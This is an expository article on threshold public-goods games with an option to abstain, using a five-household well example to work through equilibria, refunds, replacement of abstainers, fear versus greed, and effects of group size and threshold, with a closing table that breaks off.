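# Voluntary participation in threshold public-goods games: cooperators, free-riders and abstainers

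## Group projects that need enough contributors, and the freedom to stay out

A threshold public-goods game is a model of a group project that succeeds only if enough people contribute to it. Economists, political scientists and biologists use such games to study why groups sometimes fail to produce things that would benefit every member. In the voluntary version, people may also decline to take part.

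Suppose five households could share a well. At least four of them must contribute 10 each to dig it, and if fewer do, the contributors lose their money. A finished well is worth 30 to every household that signed up, whether or not it paid. A household that does not sign up uses a rain barrel instead, which is worth 10 whatever the others do. All five choose without knowing what the others will do.

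A household can take one of three roles. A cooperator signs up and pays 10, so it ends with 20 if the project succeeds (30 less the 10 it paid) and loses 10 if the project fails. A free-rider signs up but pays nothing, and gets 30 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An abstainer stays out and gets 10 either way. Many authors call free-riders "defectors" and abstainers "loners". Cooperators and free-riders together are the participants.

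A household's best choice depends on how many of the other four pay. If exactly three pay, its own 10 decides whether the well is saved, so paying brings 20 and free-riding brings 0. If all four pay, free-riding brings 30 and paying brings only 20. If two or fewer pay, the household cannot save the well and should get the barrel.

Economists call a good public when people who did not pay for it can still enjoy it, as with street lighting. The well is public only among the households that signed up, since an abstainer gives up both the benefit and the cost. People are tempted to free-ride on public goods. David Hume described the problem around 1740 in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but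 a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

Textbooks usually treat public goods as a many-person prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. This is not always true of a threshold good, which is produced only when contributions reach a set number. In the simplest case, Hume's two neighbours, each has a selfish reason to dig if he expects the other to dig too.

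A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of the well game, four households pay and the fifth free-rides. A payer who stopped paying would fall from 20 to 0, or to 10 with a barrel, and the free-rider would fall from 30 to 20 by paying. Five payers are not in equilibrium, because any one of them could stop paying and still have the well. It is also an equilibrium for all five to abstain, because a household that signed up alone would get 0 if it free-rode and lose 10 if it paid. If nobody could stay out, five free-riders without a well would be in equilibrium too, each getting 0. The barrel removes that equilibrium, since any of the five would gain by switching to it.

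### From a single decision to a changing population

The well game has more than one equilibrium, and its definition doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Evolutionary game theory studies this question by following a large population in which people meet in random groups, collect payoffs and change what they do. Biologists built the theory with offspring in mind, but "evolution" here often means cultural evolution, a change in beliefs and norms over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains. Households that copy a successful neighbour can drive the process, just as births and deaths can.

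The most common rule for how strategies spread or decline is the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979) introduced. Under this rule, a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how much its payoff exceeds the population average, and declines if it earns less.

A smaller project illustrates the rule. Two people share a well that needs a payment from both, with the same numbers as before (benefit 30, cost 10, barrel 10). A free-rider always gets 0 because the well fails unless both pay, which leaves cooperators and abstainers. Cooperators commit their money before finding out who their partner is. If 80% of the population cooperate, a cooperator gains 20 with probability 0.8 and loses 10 otherwise, an average of 14. Abstainers get 10, so cooperation spreads. If only half the population cooperate, a cooperator averages 5, and cooperation shrinks.

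To model this in rounds, we add a base income of 10 to everyone's payoff, which keeps all totals from going negative and affects only the speed of change. Each strategy's share in the next round is its current share multiplied by its total and divided by the population's average total. With 80% cooperators, the total is 24 for cooperators and 20 for the others, and the average is 23.2, so the cooperators' new share is 0.8 × 24 / 23.2, or 82.8%.

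| Round | Cooperators, starting at 80% | Cooperators, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 85.6% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 88.4% | 19.0% |

The dividing line is two thirds, where a cooperator averages 10, the same as an abstainer. Above that line the population moves towards everyone cooperating, and below it towards everyone abstaining.

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, derive the same rule from imitation, which doesn't require anyone to understand the game. Occasionally a person compares payoffs with someone picked at random and, if the other is doing better, copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A strategy nobody uses can therefore never return through imitation, because there is nobody to copy. People who instead work out which strategy currently has the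 highest payoff and switch to it follow a different rule, the best-reply dynamics, and the choice of rule can change where a population ends up.

### Enough contributors

Work on thresholds goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). In their game, each person either makes a fixed contribution or contributes nothing, and the good is provided only if enough people contribute. They showed that the efficient outcome, in which exactly enough people contribute, is an equilibrium.

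They also asked what happens if contributors get their money back when the project fails. When people choose at random with fixed probabilities, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. When people make definite choices, the refund keeps all the old equilibria and may add others, which are not necessarily good. In the example of five households, suppose four payments are required and nobody can stay out. Without a refund, either four households pay or none do. With a refund, there are also equilibria in which only one or two households offer to pay, because a household that gets its money back loses nothing by offering, and one more offer would still not bring the total to four.

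In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson generalised Hume's contrast between two neighbours and a thousand, arguing that larger groups fall further short of serving their common interest. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved a version of this claim for the threshold game. They kept the threshold fixed at some number above one, let the group grow, and assumed that everybody contributes with the same probability. In the best equilibrium of that kind, both the chance of success and the expected payoff fall as the group gets larger. The model assumes that members are identical and cannot agree among themselves who will contribute, so the result does not apply to a group that can draw up a rota.

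If one contribution is enough, the game is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In the example from *Let George Do It*, many people notice a hazard that any of them could report, but nobody calls if each assumes that somebody else will. No strategy is best in all circumstances, because a person should call only if nobody else will. With the numbers from the well example, a household that pays for certain is sure of 20. Households also average 20 when they all randomise in equilibrium, so the chance of a free well doesn't raise their average payoff.

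A project that needs everybody to contribute is a stag hunt. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes the two-person form, in which a hunter can catch a hare alone, for a small but certain gain, or go after a stag, which takes both hunters. In the two-person well, the barrel takes the place of the hare. The paper contrasts the stag hunt with altruism, which means paying a cost to help others. Selection works against altruism even once it is common, whereas hunting stags together is stable once it is common but hard to establish while it is rare. The population that started at 50% cooperators collapsed because it had too few of them for cooperation to take hold.

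Most real projects lie between the extremes. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, use the example of three people in a boat that needs two rowers. Each person does better to rest if the other two are rowing, but to row if only one of them is. They also cite the lionesses of Etosha National Park in Namibia, where some drive prey towards others lying in wait, a method that fails with two lionesses, works with three and works better with four. Their model therefore lets the return grow with each contributor beyond the threshold, whereas Palfrey and Rosenthal's good has a fixed size. The model includes cooperators and free-riders but no abstainers, who would leave the group to do something else.

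### The option of not playing

In Rousseau's original stag hunt story, from his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), a hunter can shirk in two ways, as Hauert and colleagues read it. He can go along with the stag hunters, do nothing and still share the stag, or he can leave them and catch a hare. The two-person stag hunt of the textbooks merges these, since a hunter who goes after the hare both fails to help and gives up his share of the stag. Separating the free-rider from the abstainer becomes worthwhile only when the party is larger and the threshold is below its full size.

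Social scientists began studying the freedom to leave in the 1980s, at first as a threat to cooperation. Cooperators lose the most in a failing group, so they have the most to gain by leaving. In the well game, a cooperator who leaves a doomed project for the barrel goes from −10 to 10, while a free-rider goes only from 0 to 10. In *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984) derived the prediction that an exit option would cause cooperators to leave a group, but in their experiments cooperators left no more often than defectors.

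In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) let laboratory subjects choose whether to enter particular two-person prisoner's dilemmas. Total earnings were higher when subjects had that choice, and people who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who did not. Intending cooperators entered more readily, so they met one another more often, but they showed no special skill at spotting and avoiding defectors. Orbell and Dawes also noted that most analyses of the prisoner's dilemma rested on the implicit assumption that players, like the prisoners in the game's name, cannot walk away, although in real life people usually can.

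Evolutionary theorists were also studying the option to abstain. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) cites 1993 work by the philosopher Philip Kitcher as an early example, and Batali and Kitcher compared optional and compulsory games in 1995. The version that became standard comes from *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002), which includes cooperators, free-riders, and loners, who abstain and live on a fixed income.

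The public good in this game has no threshold. An experimenter gives six players a dollar each, triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides the result equally among the six. If everyone invests, each player ends up with three dollars. But an invested dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who invested it, whatever the others do, so a selfish player keeps it. Abstainers change this incentive by making the group smaller. If only two of the six take part, each invested dollar returns $1.50 to its owner, so contributing pays. Success then draws in more participants, larger groups make free-riding attractive again, and cooperators, free-riders and abstainers replace one another in a cycle.

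In the model, people settle on a strategy before they know their group, and cooperators are no keener to enter than free-riders. The option to stay out has its effect only by making groups smaller, which is a different mechanism from the one Orbell and Dawes found.

Later research has mostly built on this game. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) adds reputation and punishment. Its examples of abstainers include villagers who skip communal festivities and firms that decline to join an alliance. *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods* (2024) looks at rewards. Most threshold models, from Palfrey and Rosenthal to Pacheco and colleagues, include no abstainers, and the best-known evolutionary model that does include them has no threshold.

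Combining thresholds with voluntary participation takes more than adding abstainers to the threshold game, because abstention has a different effect there. In the tripled pool, each player who stays out raises the return the remaining players get on their own dollar. In the well game, if two of the five households choose the barrel, the remaining three can all pay and still not get a well, unless someone else fills the empty places.

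## Writing down the payoffs

The numbers in the well game come from a laboratory experiment in Mori, Hanaki and Kameda (2024), *An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration*. Each player started with 10 points, which group members could contribute to the project or keep, and the threshold was two, four or five contributors.

In the usual notation, the group size n is 5, the benefit b is 30, the cost c is 10, the outside payoff σ is 10, and the threshold q is 2, 4 or 5. Mori and colleagues include the starting 10 points in their payoffs, so a successful cooperator ends with 30, a successful free-rider with 40 and an abstainer with 20. Subtracting those 10 points gives 20, 30 and 10, as in the well game. This keeps the differences between payoffs the same but changes their ratios. An abstainer's payoff falls from two thirds of a successful cooperator's to half.

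A participant's payoff depends on how many of the other four members pay:

| Other members who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, threshold 2 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Free-rider, threshold 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperator, threshold 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Free-rider, threshold 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Cooperator, threshold 5 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
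| Free-rider, threshold 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstainer, any threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For each threshold q, paying is the best choice only in the column where exactly q − 1 others pay. With a threshold of 5, any group that includes a free-rider fails.

Several decisions lie behind these numbers, and a modeller who changes one of them can end up with a different game.

### A fixed benefit or a rising one

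The political scientist Russell Hardin called a good like the well a step good, because it is worth nothing below the threshold and further contributions above it add nothing. In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) compare such goods with others by listing what a free-rider would gain by contributing, for each possible number of other contributors, starting from zero. For the well with a threshold of 4, the list is −10, −10, −10, 20, −10. For the tripled pool, where an invested dollar returns 50 cents, every entry is −50 cents.

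A step function suits a well, a bridge or a vote that needs a majority. Other projects, like the lionesses' hunt, keep improving as more people join. Suppose that each payment is worth 7.5 to every member once four have paid, so that four payments bring 30 each and five bring 37.5. The fifth payer then loses 2.5 by paying, instead of the 10 he would lose with a step good, so he is still tempted to free-ride, but much less.

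With a threshold of 2, the same change removes the temptation to free-ride. If two payments bring 30 and each further payment adds 15, a third payer spends 10 to get 15. Anyone who expects at least one other person to pay does better by paying too. A modeller who wants to study free-riding therefore has to check that a contribution beyond the threshold costs its giver more than it returns.

People may also not know the threshold. If the ground might be rocky, so that the well is equally likely to need four or five payments, four payers succeed half the time and expect a benefit of 15 each. A fifth payer raises that to 30 at a cost of 10, so he gains by paying. To a contributor, an uncertain threshold works like a return that rises with contributions. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, assume this kind of uncertainty and let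 people give any amount. Under fairly general conditions, they find a single equilibrium for two contributors, whereas a known threshold typically produces a continuum of equilibria.

Each contributor's cost can also vary. If the well costs 40 in total, four contributors pay 10 each but five pay only 8. Peña and colleagues show that this makes little difference to the structure of a step game. As long as costs are positive and the decisive contributor gains more than he pays, a player gains by contributing if his contribution meets the threshold, and loses if the threshold would be missed anyway or met without him. A fixed cost of 10 simplifies the game but keeps this pattern.

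### Money back if the project fails

In the running example, payers lose their money if the project fails. Economists who study fund drives for public radio or appeals for new university buildings often assume the organisers return it. Barbieri and Malueg call the version with a refund a "subscription game" and the version without one a "contribution game".

A refund reduces a cooperator's risk. Without one, a household that pays does better on average than with the barrel only if the well succeeds more than two thirds of the time. With one, the household gets 20 or 0, so the well has to succeed only more than half the time. The household still risks ending up without the barrel it passed up, because the refund returns only its 10. In a game without abstainers, a refund removes the whole penalty for failing, and if all five must pay for the well to succeed, contributing with a refund can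 never turn out worse than free-riding.

The effect of refunds on contributions is less clear than the payoffs suggest. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested a money-back guarantee in three replications of an experiment, and it did no better than a standard dilemma without one. They had expected this because someone who thinks the guarantee will reassure the others also expects the project to succeed without him, so he is tempted to keep his money. They also tested a "fair share" rule, which made everyone pay if the project succeeded, and contributions rose significantly. Under that rule, expecting success doesn't tempt anyone to hold back, since holding back saves nothing if the project succeeds. The subjects' stated expectations only partly supported this explanation, and the researchers concluded that motives mattered too.

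Other experimenters had better results with refunds. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, varied the letters that 3,000 households received from a university raising money for a project, and promising a refund increased donations. (Announcing that 67% of the goal was already in hand, rather than 10%, increased donations nearly sixfold.) Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, also found in the laboratory that a money-back guarantee encouraged giving. People in both studies chose how much to give, and Cadsby and Maynes found that this by itself raised contributions compared with an all-or-nothing choice. None of these experiments offered an outside payoff like the barrel, so they don't show how much a refund would help in a game with abstainers.

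### What abstainers give up

A household that takes the barrel gets no water from the well. If it could have both, abstaining would always beat free-riding, because an abstainer would have 40 if the well succeeded and 10 if it failed, while a free-rider would have 30 and 0. Nobody would then sign up without paying.

Cooperators would also have less reason to join. A household that pays would give up the barrel as well as its contribution of 10, so contributing would in effect cost 20. The three options would reduce to two, paying and not paying.

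Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, show how serious this problem is even when participants cooperate perfectly. They consider schemes in which each participant pays according to how much he values the good. In one example, two people have 3 and 4 units of money. If both take part, the first pays 2 and the second pays 3, which buys 5 units of the good and gives the first person a welfare of 4.22. If the first stays out, he keeps his 3 units of money and still enjoys the 3 units of the good that the second buys, so his welfare is 5.20. The second also does better by staying out if the first takes part, with 6.08 against 5.83. Saijo and Yamato prove that no scheme of this type can give everyone a reason to participate in all such economies, and that the problem gets worse as the number of people grows.

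A model with both free-riders and abstainers needs either a good that members can withhold from outsiders, like a club's facilities or a company's profits, or an outside option that makes the good worthless to anyone who chooses that option. For example, a household with a private flood wall around its house gains nothing more from a village dam.

### Choosing before the group is known

Players in the running example choose among all three roles without knowing who will be in their group or how many others have signed up. Hauert and colleagues make the same assumption.

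The assumption matters because people who see someone stay out can respond to it. Suppose five households can dig a well that needs four payments, and everyone sees one of them choose the barrel. The remaining four know that the well needs all of them to pay, so free-riding is pointless. If they couldn't see that choice, each might still hope that the other four would pay. Saijo and Yamato let people see who is taking part before they decide anything else, which is reasonable for a small club whose members know one another. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies repeated games in which people can also respond to what the group did in the previous round.

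Blind choice makes the payoffs easy to calculate. Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, free-riders and abstainers in a large population. For now, assume that groups contain only people who signed up. Each of the other four members is then a cooperator with probability f = x/(x + y), the cooperation rate, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly k of the n − 1 others contribute follows the binomial formula, the same one that gives the chance of k heads in n − 1 tosses of a biased coin:

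P(k) = [(n − 1)! / (k! (n − 1 − k)!)] × f^k × (1 − f)^(n − 1 − k)

Adding up these probabilities gives the average payoffs without a refund:

- Cooperator: b × (chance that at least q − 1 of the others contribute) − c
- Free-rider: b × (chance that at least q of the others contribute)
- Abstainer: σ

A cooperator needs one fewer contributor among the others than a free-rider does, because he supplies one himself. Subtracting the free-rider's payoff from the cooperator's leaves b × P(q − 1) − c, where P(q − 1) is the pivotal probability, the chance that one's own contribution decides the outcome. Contributing gives a higher payoff than free-riding when this probability is greater than c/b, which is one third in the running example.

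Suppose 80% of participants cooperate and the threshold is 4. The chance that exactly three of the other four cooperate is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2, or 41%, and the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, also 41%. A cooperator's group reaches the threshold in both cases, so a cooperator averages 30 × 0.82 − 10 = 14.6. A free-rider's group reaches it only in the second case, so a free-rider averages 12.3. Both do better than an abstainer, who gets 10. With a threshold of 2 and the same cooperation rate, a free-rider averages 29.2 and a cooperator 20.0. With a threshold of 5, a cooperator averages 2.3 and a free-rider gets nothing, so abstaining is best.

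The formula assumes that participants do not sort themselves into groups. If cooperators tend to sign up with friends who also cooperate, they meet more contributors than f implies. The formula also assumes a very large population, but this matters less. If exactly 24 of the 30 other people in a room cooperate, the chance that at least three of four randomly chosen people cooperate is 83%, compared with 82% from the formula.

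Mori and colleagues use the same formula but replace f with a player's belief about how likely the others are to cooperate. Two players in the same game can therefore have different best choices if one is more optimistic.

### How good the outside option should be

The outside payoff σ has to lie between 0 and b − c, which is 20 in the running example. If σ were negative, free-riding would always beat abstaining, because a free-rider never gets less than 0. If σ were above 20, abstaining would yield more than even a successful cooperator earns. Nobody would contribute, so every project would fail and free-riders would do better to abstain too. Hauert and colleagues impose the equivalent condition on the tripled pool, requiring that staying out be better than being in a group of free-riders and worse than being in a group of cooperators.

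Within this range, a cooperator does better than an abstainer if the project's chance of success, given his own contribution, is greater than (σ + c)/b. The required chance rises with the outside payoff σ. It is two thirds when σ is 10 and would be five sixths if σ were 15.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, allow negative outside payoffs as well, because leaving a group can make people worse off. A researcher who leaves a team, for example, may gain prestige or lose the chance to collaborate. Their model also includes punishment, so the simple comparison with a free-rider's guaranteed 0 does not apply.

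### Who takes the empty place

In the formulas above, people who abstain do not affect the groups, because other participants fill their places. This fits a start-up company, which consists only of people who chose to join, but not a hamlet of five households with one possible well, where nobody replaces a household that chooses the barrel.

Mori and colleagues describe both situations, and those between them, with one number, ρ (rho), which runs from 0 to 1. Here it is called the absentee weight. It measures how far abstainers count as empty places in the group. The formulas for the payoffs stay the same, except that an effective cooperation rate replaces f:

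effective cooperation rate = x / (x + y + ρz)

At ρ = 0 abstainers drop out of the fraction, which leaves f. At ρ = 1 the denominator is the whole population, so the rate is x. At ρ = 0.5, for example, half of the abstainers still take up a place in the group, receiving their outside payoff but contributing nothing. This could happen when a group has trouble recruiting replacements, or when a contract keeps a departing member formally enrolled for a while.

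The absentee weight can decide whether joining is worthwhile. Suppose half of the population cooperates, a tenth free-rides and the other 40% abstain, and the threshold is 4:

| Absentee weight ρ | Effective cooperation rate | Cooperator's average | Free-rider's average | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 1.9 | 10 |

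The players behave the same way in all three rows. A cooperator does well when others fill the empty places, but would do better by abstaining if those places stay empty.

Earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions about outside options partly because they made different assumptions about ρ. In an experiment by Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu, people in a fixed village could pay towards a shared dam or protect only their own house. Those who protected only their own house left fewer people to pay for the dam, so ρ was 1. Climate policy and national health care are similar, since nobody can form a new country out of the people who are willing to pay. For business ventures and research teams, ρ is closer to 0.

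One number is enough because the well is worth 30 to each member however many share it, so a free-rider harms the others only by taking up a place. This changes if members divide the good. *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, a study of games with varying group sizes, includes a threshold game in which the total return grows with the number of contributors and everyone present takes an equal share. Four contributors then split the return five ways if a free-rider joins them, but only four ways if the fifth place is empty. The others therefore do better with an empty place than with a free-rider, and ρ alone does not capture this. Abstainers can also directly harm or benefit the group they leave, as when an influential member takes expertise away with him. Song and colleagues use a separate parameter for that effect.

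### When too few people join

If few people sign up, some participants may have no group to join. In the experiment by Mori and colleagues, groups had exactly five members, and anyone left over received the outside payoff of 10 points. If 23 people joined, 20 played in four groups and three were left over.

The rule matters most when nearly everyone abstains. In the hamlet, a household that signs up alone does worse than it would with the barrel, unless left-over players get the outside payoff. In that case it gets 10, the same as if it had stayed out, so it loses nothing by trying to join.

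Hauert and colleagues draw a group at random, and some members may decline to play. If only one person is willing to play, that person must act as an abstainer. This happens often when abstainers are common. In groups of five drawn from a population with 90% abstainers, about two thirds of those willing to play find no partner. Without the rule, a lone cooperator would triple his own dollar and keep all of it, so the game would no longer involve a public good. Chen and colleagues likewise cancel the game and pay everyone the outside payoff if fewer than two people take part.

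With a threshold, two participants may be too few. If the well needs four payments and only three households have signed up, the project cannot succeed. A modeller has to decide whether the project goes ahead and the payers lose their money, or the group disbands and everyone goes back to the barrel. Disbanding works as a partial refund, because it protects payers when too few households sign up but not when enough sign up and too many of them free-ride.

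The difference can be large. In the last row of the table above, where nobody fills the empty places, a cooperator is in a group with fewer than four participants 52% of the time. If those groups disband and their members each get 10, the cooperator's average payoff rises from −0.6 to 9.9, almost the same as an abstainer's.

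## Finding the equilibria when everyone has the same costs and benefits

Suppose first that there is no barrel, so every household must either pay or free-ride. Paying is then better than free-riding if a contribution decides the outcome more than a third of the time. With a threshold of 4, a contribution decides the outcome with probability 4f³(1 − f), where f is the cooperation rate.

| Cooperation rate f | Pivotal probability | Cooperator's average | Free-rider's average |
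|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | −9.2 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 25% | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 35% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 42% | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 29% | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 20.0 | 30.0 |

A single contribution rarely matters when few people cooperate, because a group seldom has three other contributors, or when nearly everyone does, because all four of the others usually contribute. The pivotal probability peaks at 42%, when three quarters of the population cooperate. For thresholds above one, it peaks at a cooperation rate of (q − 1)/(n − 1), the rate at which exactly q − 1 of the others are most likely to contribute.

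### How many equilibria there are

With a threshold of 4, the pivotal probability equals one third at two cooperation rates, 0.586 and 0.876. At these rates, called roots, paying and free-riding give the same payoff, so nobody gains by switching and both rates are equilibria. An equilibrium at 0.876 can mean that 87.6% of people always pay, or that everyone pays with a probability of 87.6%. The average payoff is the same in either case.

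Only the upper root is stable. If the cooperation rate falls slightly below 0.876, paying becomes more profitable than free-riding and the rate recovers. If it rises slightly above, free-riding becomes more profitable and the rate falls back. The lower root is unstable because paying is more profitable just above 0.586, so the rate climbs to 0.876, while free-riding is more profitable just below it, so the rate falls until nobody pays for wells. That last state is also stable, since a lone payer would lose 10.

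A higher cost brings the two roots closer together. At a cost of about 12.66 they merge into one, at 0.75, and any fall below it makes cooperation collapse. At a cost of 13, a contribution would have to decide the outcome more than 43% of the time to be worthwhile. It never does, so there is no root and everyone ends up free-riding.

Peña and colleagues prove a general rule that the number of roots equals the number of sign changes in their list of gains from contributing, or is smaller by an even number. With a threshold of 4, the list (−10, −10, −10, 20, −10) changes sign twice, so there are two roots or none. (The single root at a cost of 12.66 counts double.) If one contribution is enough, the list starts with 20 and then stays at −10. It changes sign once, so there is exactly one root, at 0.240, which is stable because contributing is worthwhile when cooperators are rare. If all five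 must contribute, only the last entry is positive. There is again one root, at 0.760, but it is unstable, and the population ends with everyone or nobody contributing.

The same rule applies when payers get their 10 back if the project fails. For a threshold of 4, the list becomes 0, 0, 0, 20, −10. It changes sign once, and the only root is stable. At this root, 8/9 or 89%, a payer's expected gain from being decisive (and gaining 20) exactly balances the expected loss from being unneeded (and wasting 10). A population that starts with any cooperators moves towards this rate, so the refund removes the danger of collapse and raises the stable cooperation rate by about one percentage point.

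### Fear and greed

People have two selfish reasons not to pay. They may expect too few others to pay, in which case their money would be wasted, or they may expect enough others to pay without them. Psychologists call these motives fear and greed. With a threshold of 4, free-riding is the better choice when the cooperation rate is below 0.586 (fear) or above 0.876 (greed).

The threshold determines how much each motive matters. If one payment is enough, nobody has to fear that his payment will be wasted because too few others pay. If all five must pay, greed doesn't matter, because the project fails if anyone free-rides. With a threshold of 2, fear matters only below 0.124, and greed matters everywhere above 0.414.

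In *Provision of step-level public goods*, Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) tried to separate fear from greed in the laboratory. Twelve groups of five people played games in which three contributions were enough to provide the good. The first version included both motives, the second removed fear, and the third removed greed. Both motives reduced contributions, greed more than fear.

Mori and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing what people did with what they expected others to do. If greed were strong, free-riding should have become more common again among people who expected a great deal of cooperation, but it declined almost steadily as expected cooperation rose. The number of cooperators a person expected also predicted their choice better than the pivotal probability calculated from that number. In theory, people who expect a lot of cooperation have a reason to free-ride,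 but these players mostly ignored it, so the theory's upper root may understate how much people cooperate. The other experiment changed the payoffs, whereas Mori and colleagues inferred motives from beliefs, and neither result refutes the other.

### A single group that can divide the work

Five neighbours who know one another can agree who pays for the well, so they can do better than a population of strangers, who must rely on chance to bring enough payers together. With a threshold of 4, there are five equilibria in which exactly four neighbours pay, one for each possible free-rider, and a sixth in which nobody pays. With a threshold of 2, there are ten equilibria in which exactly two pay, plus the equilibrium in which nobody pays.

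Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, list the equilibria for a group of four. For thresholds of one, two, three and four, there are respectively four, seven, five and two equilibria in which everyone makes a definite choice. There are many more in which some members make a definite choice and others randomise. A group with no way to settle on one of these equilibria can easily fail to reach any of them.

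When exactly q members pay, no contribution is wasted. Four payers and one free-rider average 22 each, compared with 17.7 at the upper root, where some groups have too few payers and others have five. With a threshold of 2, the gap is larger, 26 against 16.5. But members must be able to tell one another apart to assign these roles, and some must accept paying while a neighbour gets the well for free.

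### Larger groups

Nöldeke and Peña's result that larger groups do worse when nobody assigns roles is easy to see in the well game. The table keeps the threshold at 4 and the benefit at 30 per household, and changes only the size of the group:

| Group size | Cooperation rate at the best equilibrium | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 17.7 |
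| 6 | 66% | 66% | 13.3 |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An extra member has two opposite effects. If everyone were as willing to pay as before, one more potential payer would make success more likely. But each person's contribution is also less likely to be decisive, so people become less willing to pay. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the second effect is always stronger at the best equilibrium when the threshold is above one. In a group of seven, the chance that a contribution is decisive never exceeds 31%, which is less than the required third, so no positive rate of cooperation can last.

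Some projects can survive in groups of any size. With a threshold of 2, the peak of the pivotal probability falls towards 37% as the group grows, so it always stays above a third. Each person's probability of paying shrinks towards zero, but the expected number of payers settles at about 1.5. The well then succeeds about 45% of the time, and each member's average payoff is 13.4. Palfrey and Rosenthal observed in 1984 that equilibria with randomised choices "disappear" in large populations. Nöldeke and Peña showed that the chance of getting the well can stay above zero even as each person's chance of paying vanishes.

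Larger groups can also spend more in total and still fail to reach the threshold more often. If the cost is low, the expected number of payers rises with group size in sufficiently large groups. For a threshold of 2 and a benefit of 30, the cost must be below about 3.4.

Experiments support only part of this theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reviews tests of the volunteer's dilemma, in which a single contribution is enough. According to the review, people do contribute less often in larger groups, as predicted, but the experiments typically do not find that larger groups fail more often to provide the good.

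The result also depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2023), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, hold constant the number of free-riders that a project can tolerate, so the threshold rises with the group. Their examples include computer security, where a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left openings. In such cases, the cooperation rate at the stable root rises with group size and approaches 100%. In the well game with one tolerated free-rider, the rate is 88% in a group of five and 94% in a group of ten.

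Members of the group of ten average 16.9, slightly less than the 17.7 in the group of five. Cooperation is also harder to establish in the group of ten, where it collapses if the initial cooperation rate is below 82%, compared with 59% in the group of five. In very large groups, it survives only if nearly everyone cooperates from the beginning.

Shrinking a group while keeping its threshold has the reverse effect, up to a point. In the table, the cooperation rate rises as the group shrinks from six members to four, but a group of three could not dig the well. Károlyi and Scheuring find a similar pattern in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*. As a population becomes less dense, the share of cooperators rises until everyone cooperates, and then cooperation suddenly disappears below a critical density.

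### Higher thresholds

*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) shows that if paying is expensive, cooperation can be stable when the threshold is low or high but not when it is in between. A well that needs more payers is therefore not always harder to provide.

The peak probability that a member's payment is decisive is lowest for intermediate thresholds. In a group of five that needs three payments, a member's payment is decisive if exactly two of the other four pay. This happens at most 37.5% of the time, when half the population cooperates. If the group needs four payments, exactly three others must pay, which happens at most about 42% of the time, when three quarters cooperate. If it needs all five, the other four must all pay, which is certain when everyone cooperates.

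Suppose a payment costs 12 instead of 10, and so must be decisive 40% of the time. In groups of five, cooperation is then possible with a threshold of 2 or 4 but not with a threshold of 3. If a payment costs 15, only the thresholds of 1 and 5 remain. De Jaegher connects this to the idea that harsh conditions encourage cooperation, which goes back at least to the naturalist Peter Kropotkin. Predators that hunt larger prey need more hunters for a catch, and each hunter could therefore gain more by helping.

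At the usual cost of 10, cooperation is possible with every threshold:

| Threshold | Cooperation collapses below | Stable cooperation rate | Chance of success | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 24% | 75% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 12% | 41% | 69% | 16.5 |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | 72% | 15.3 |
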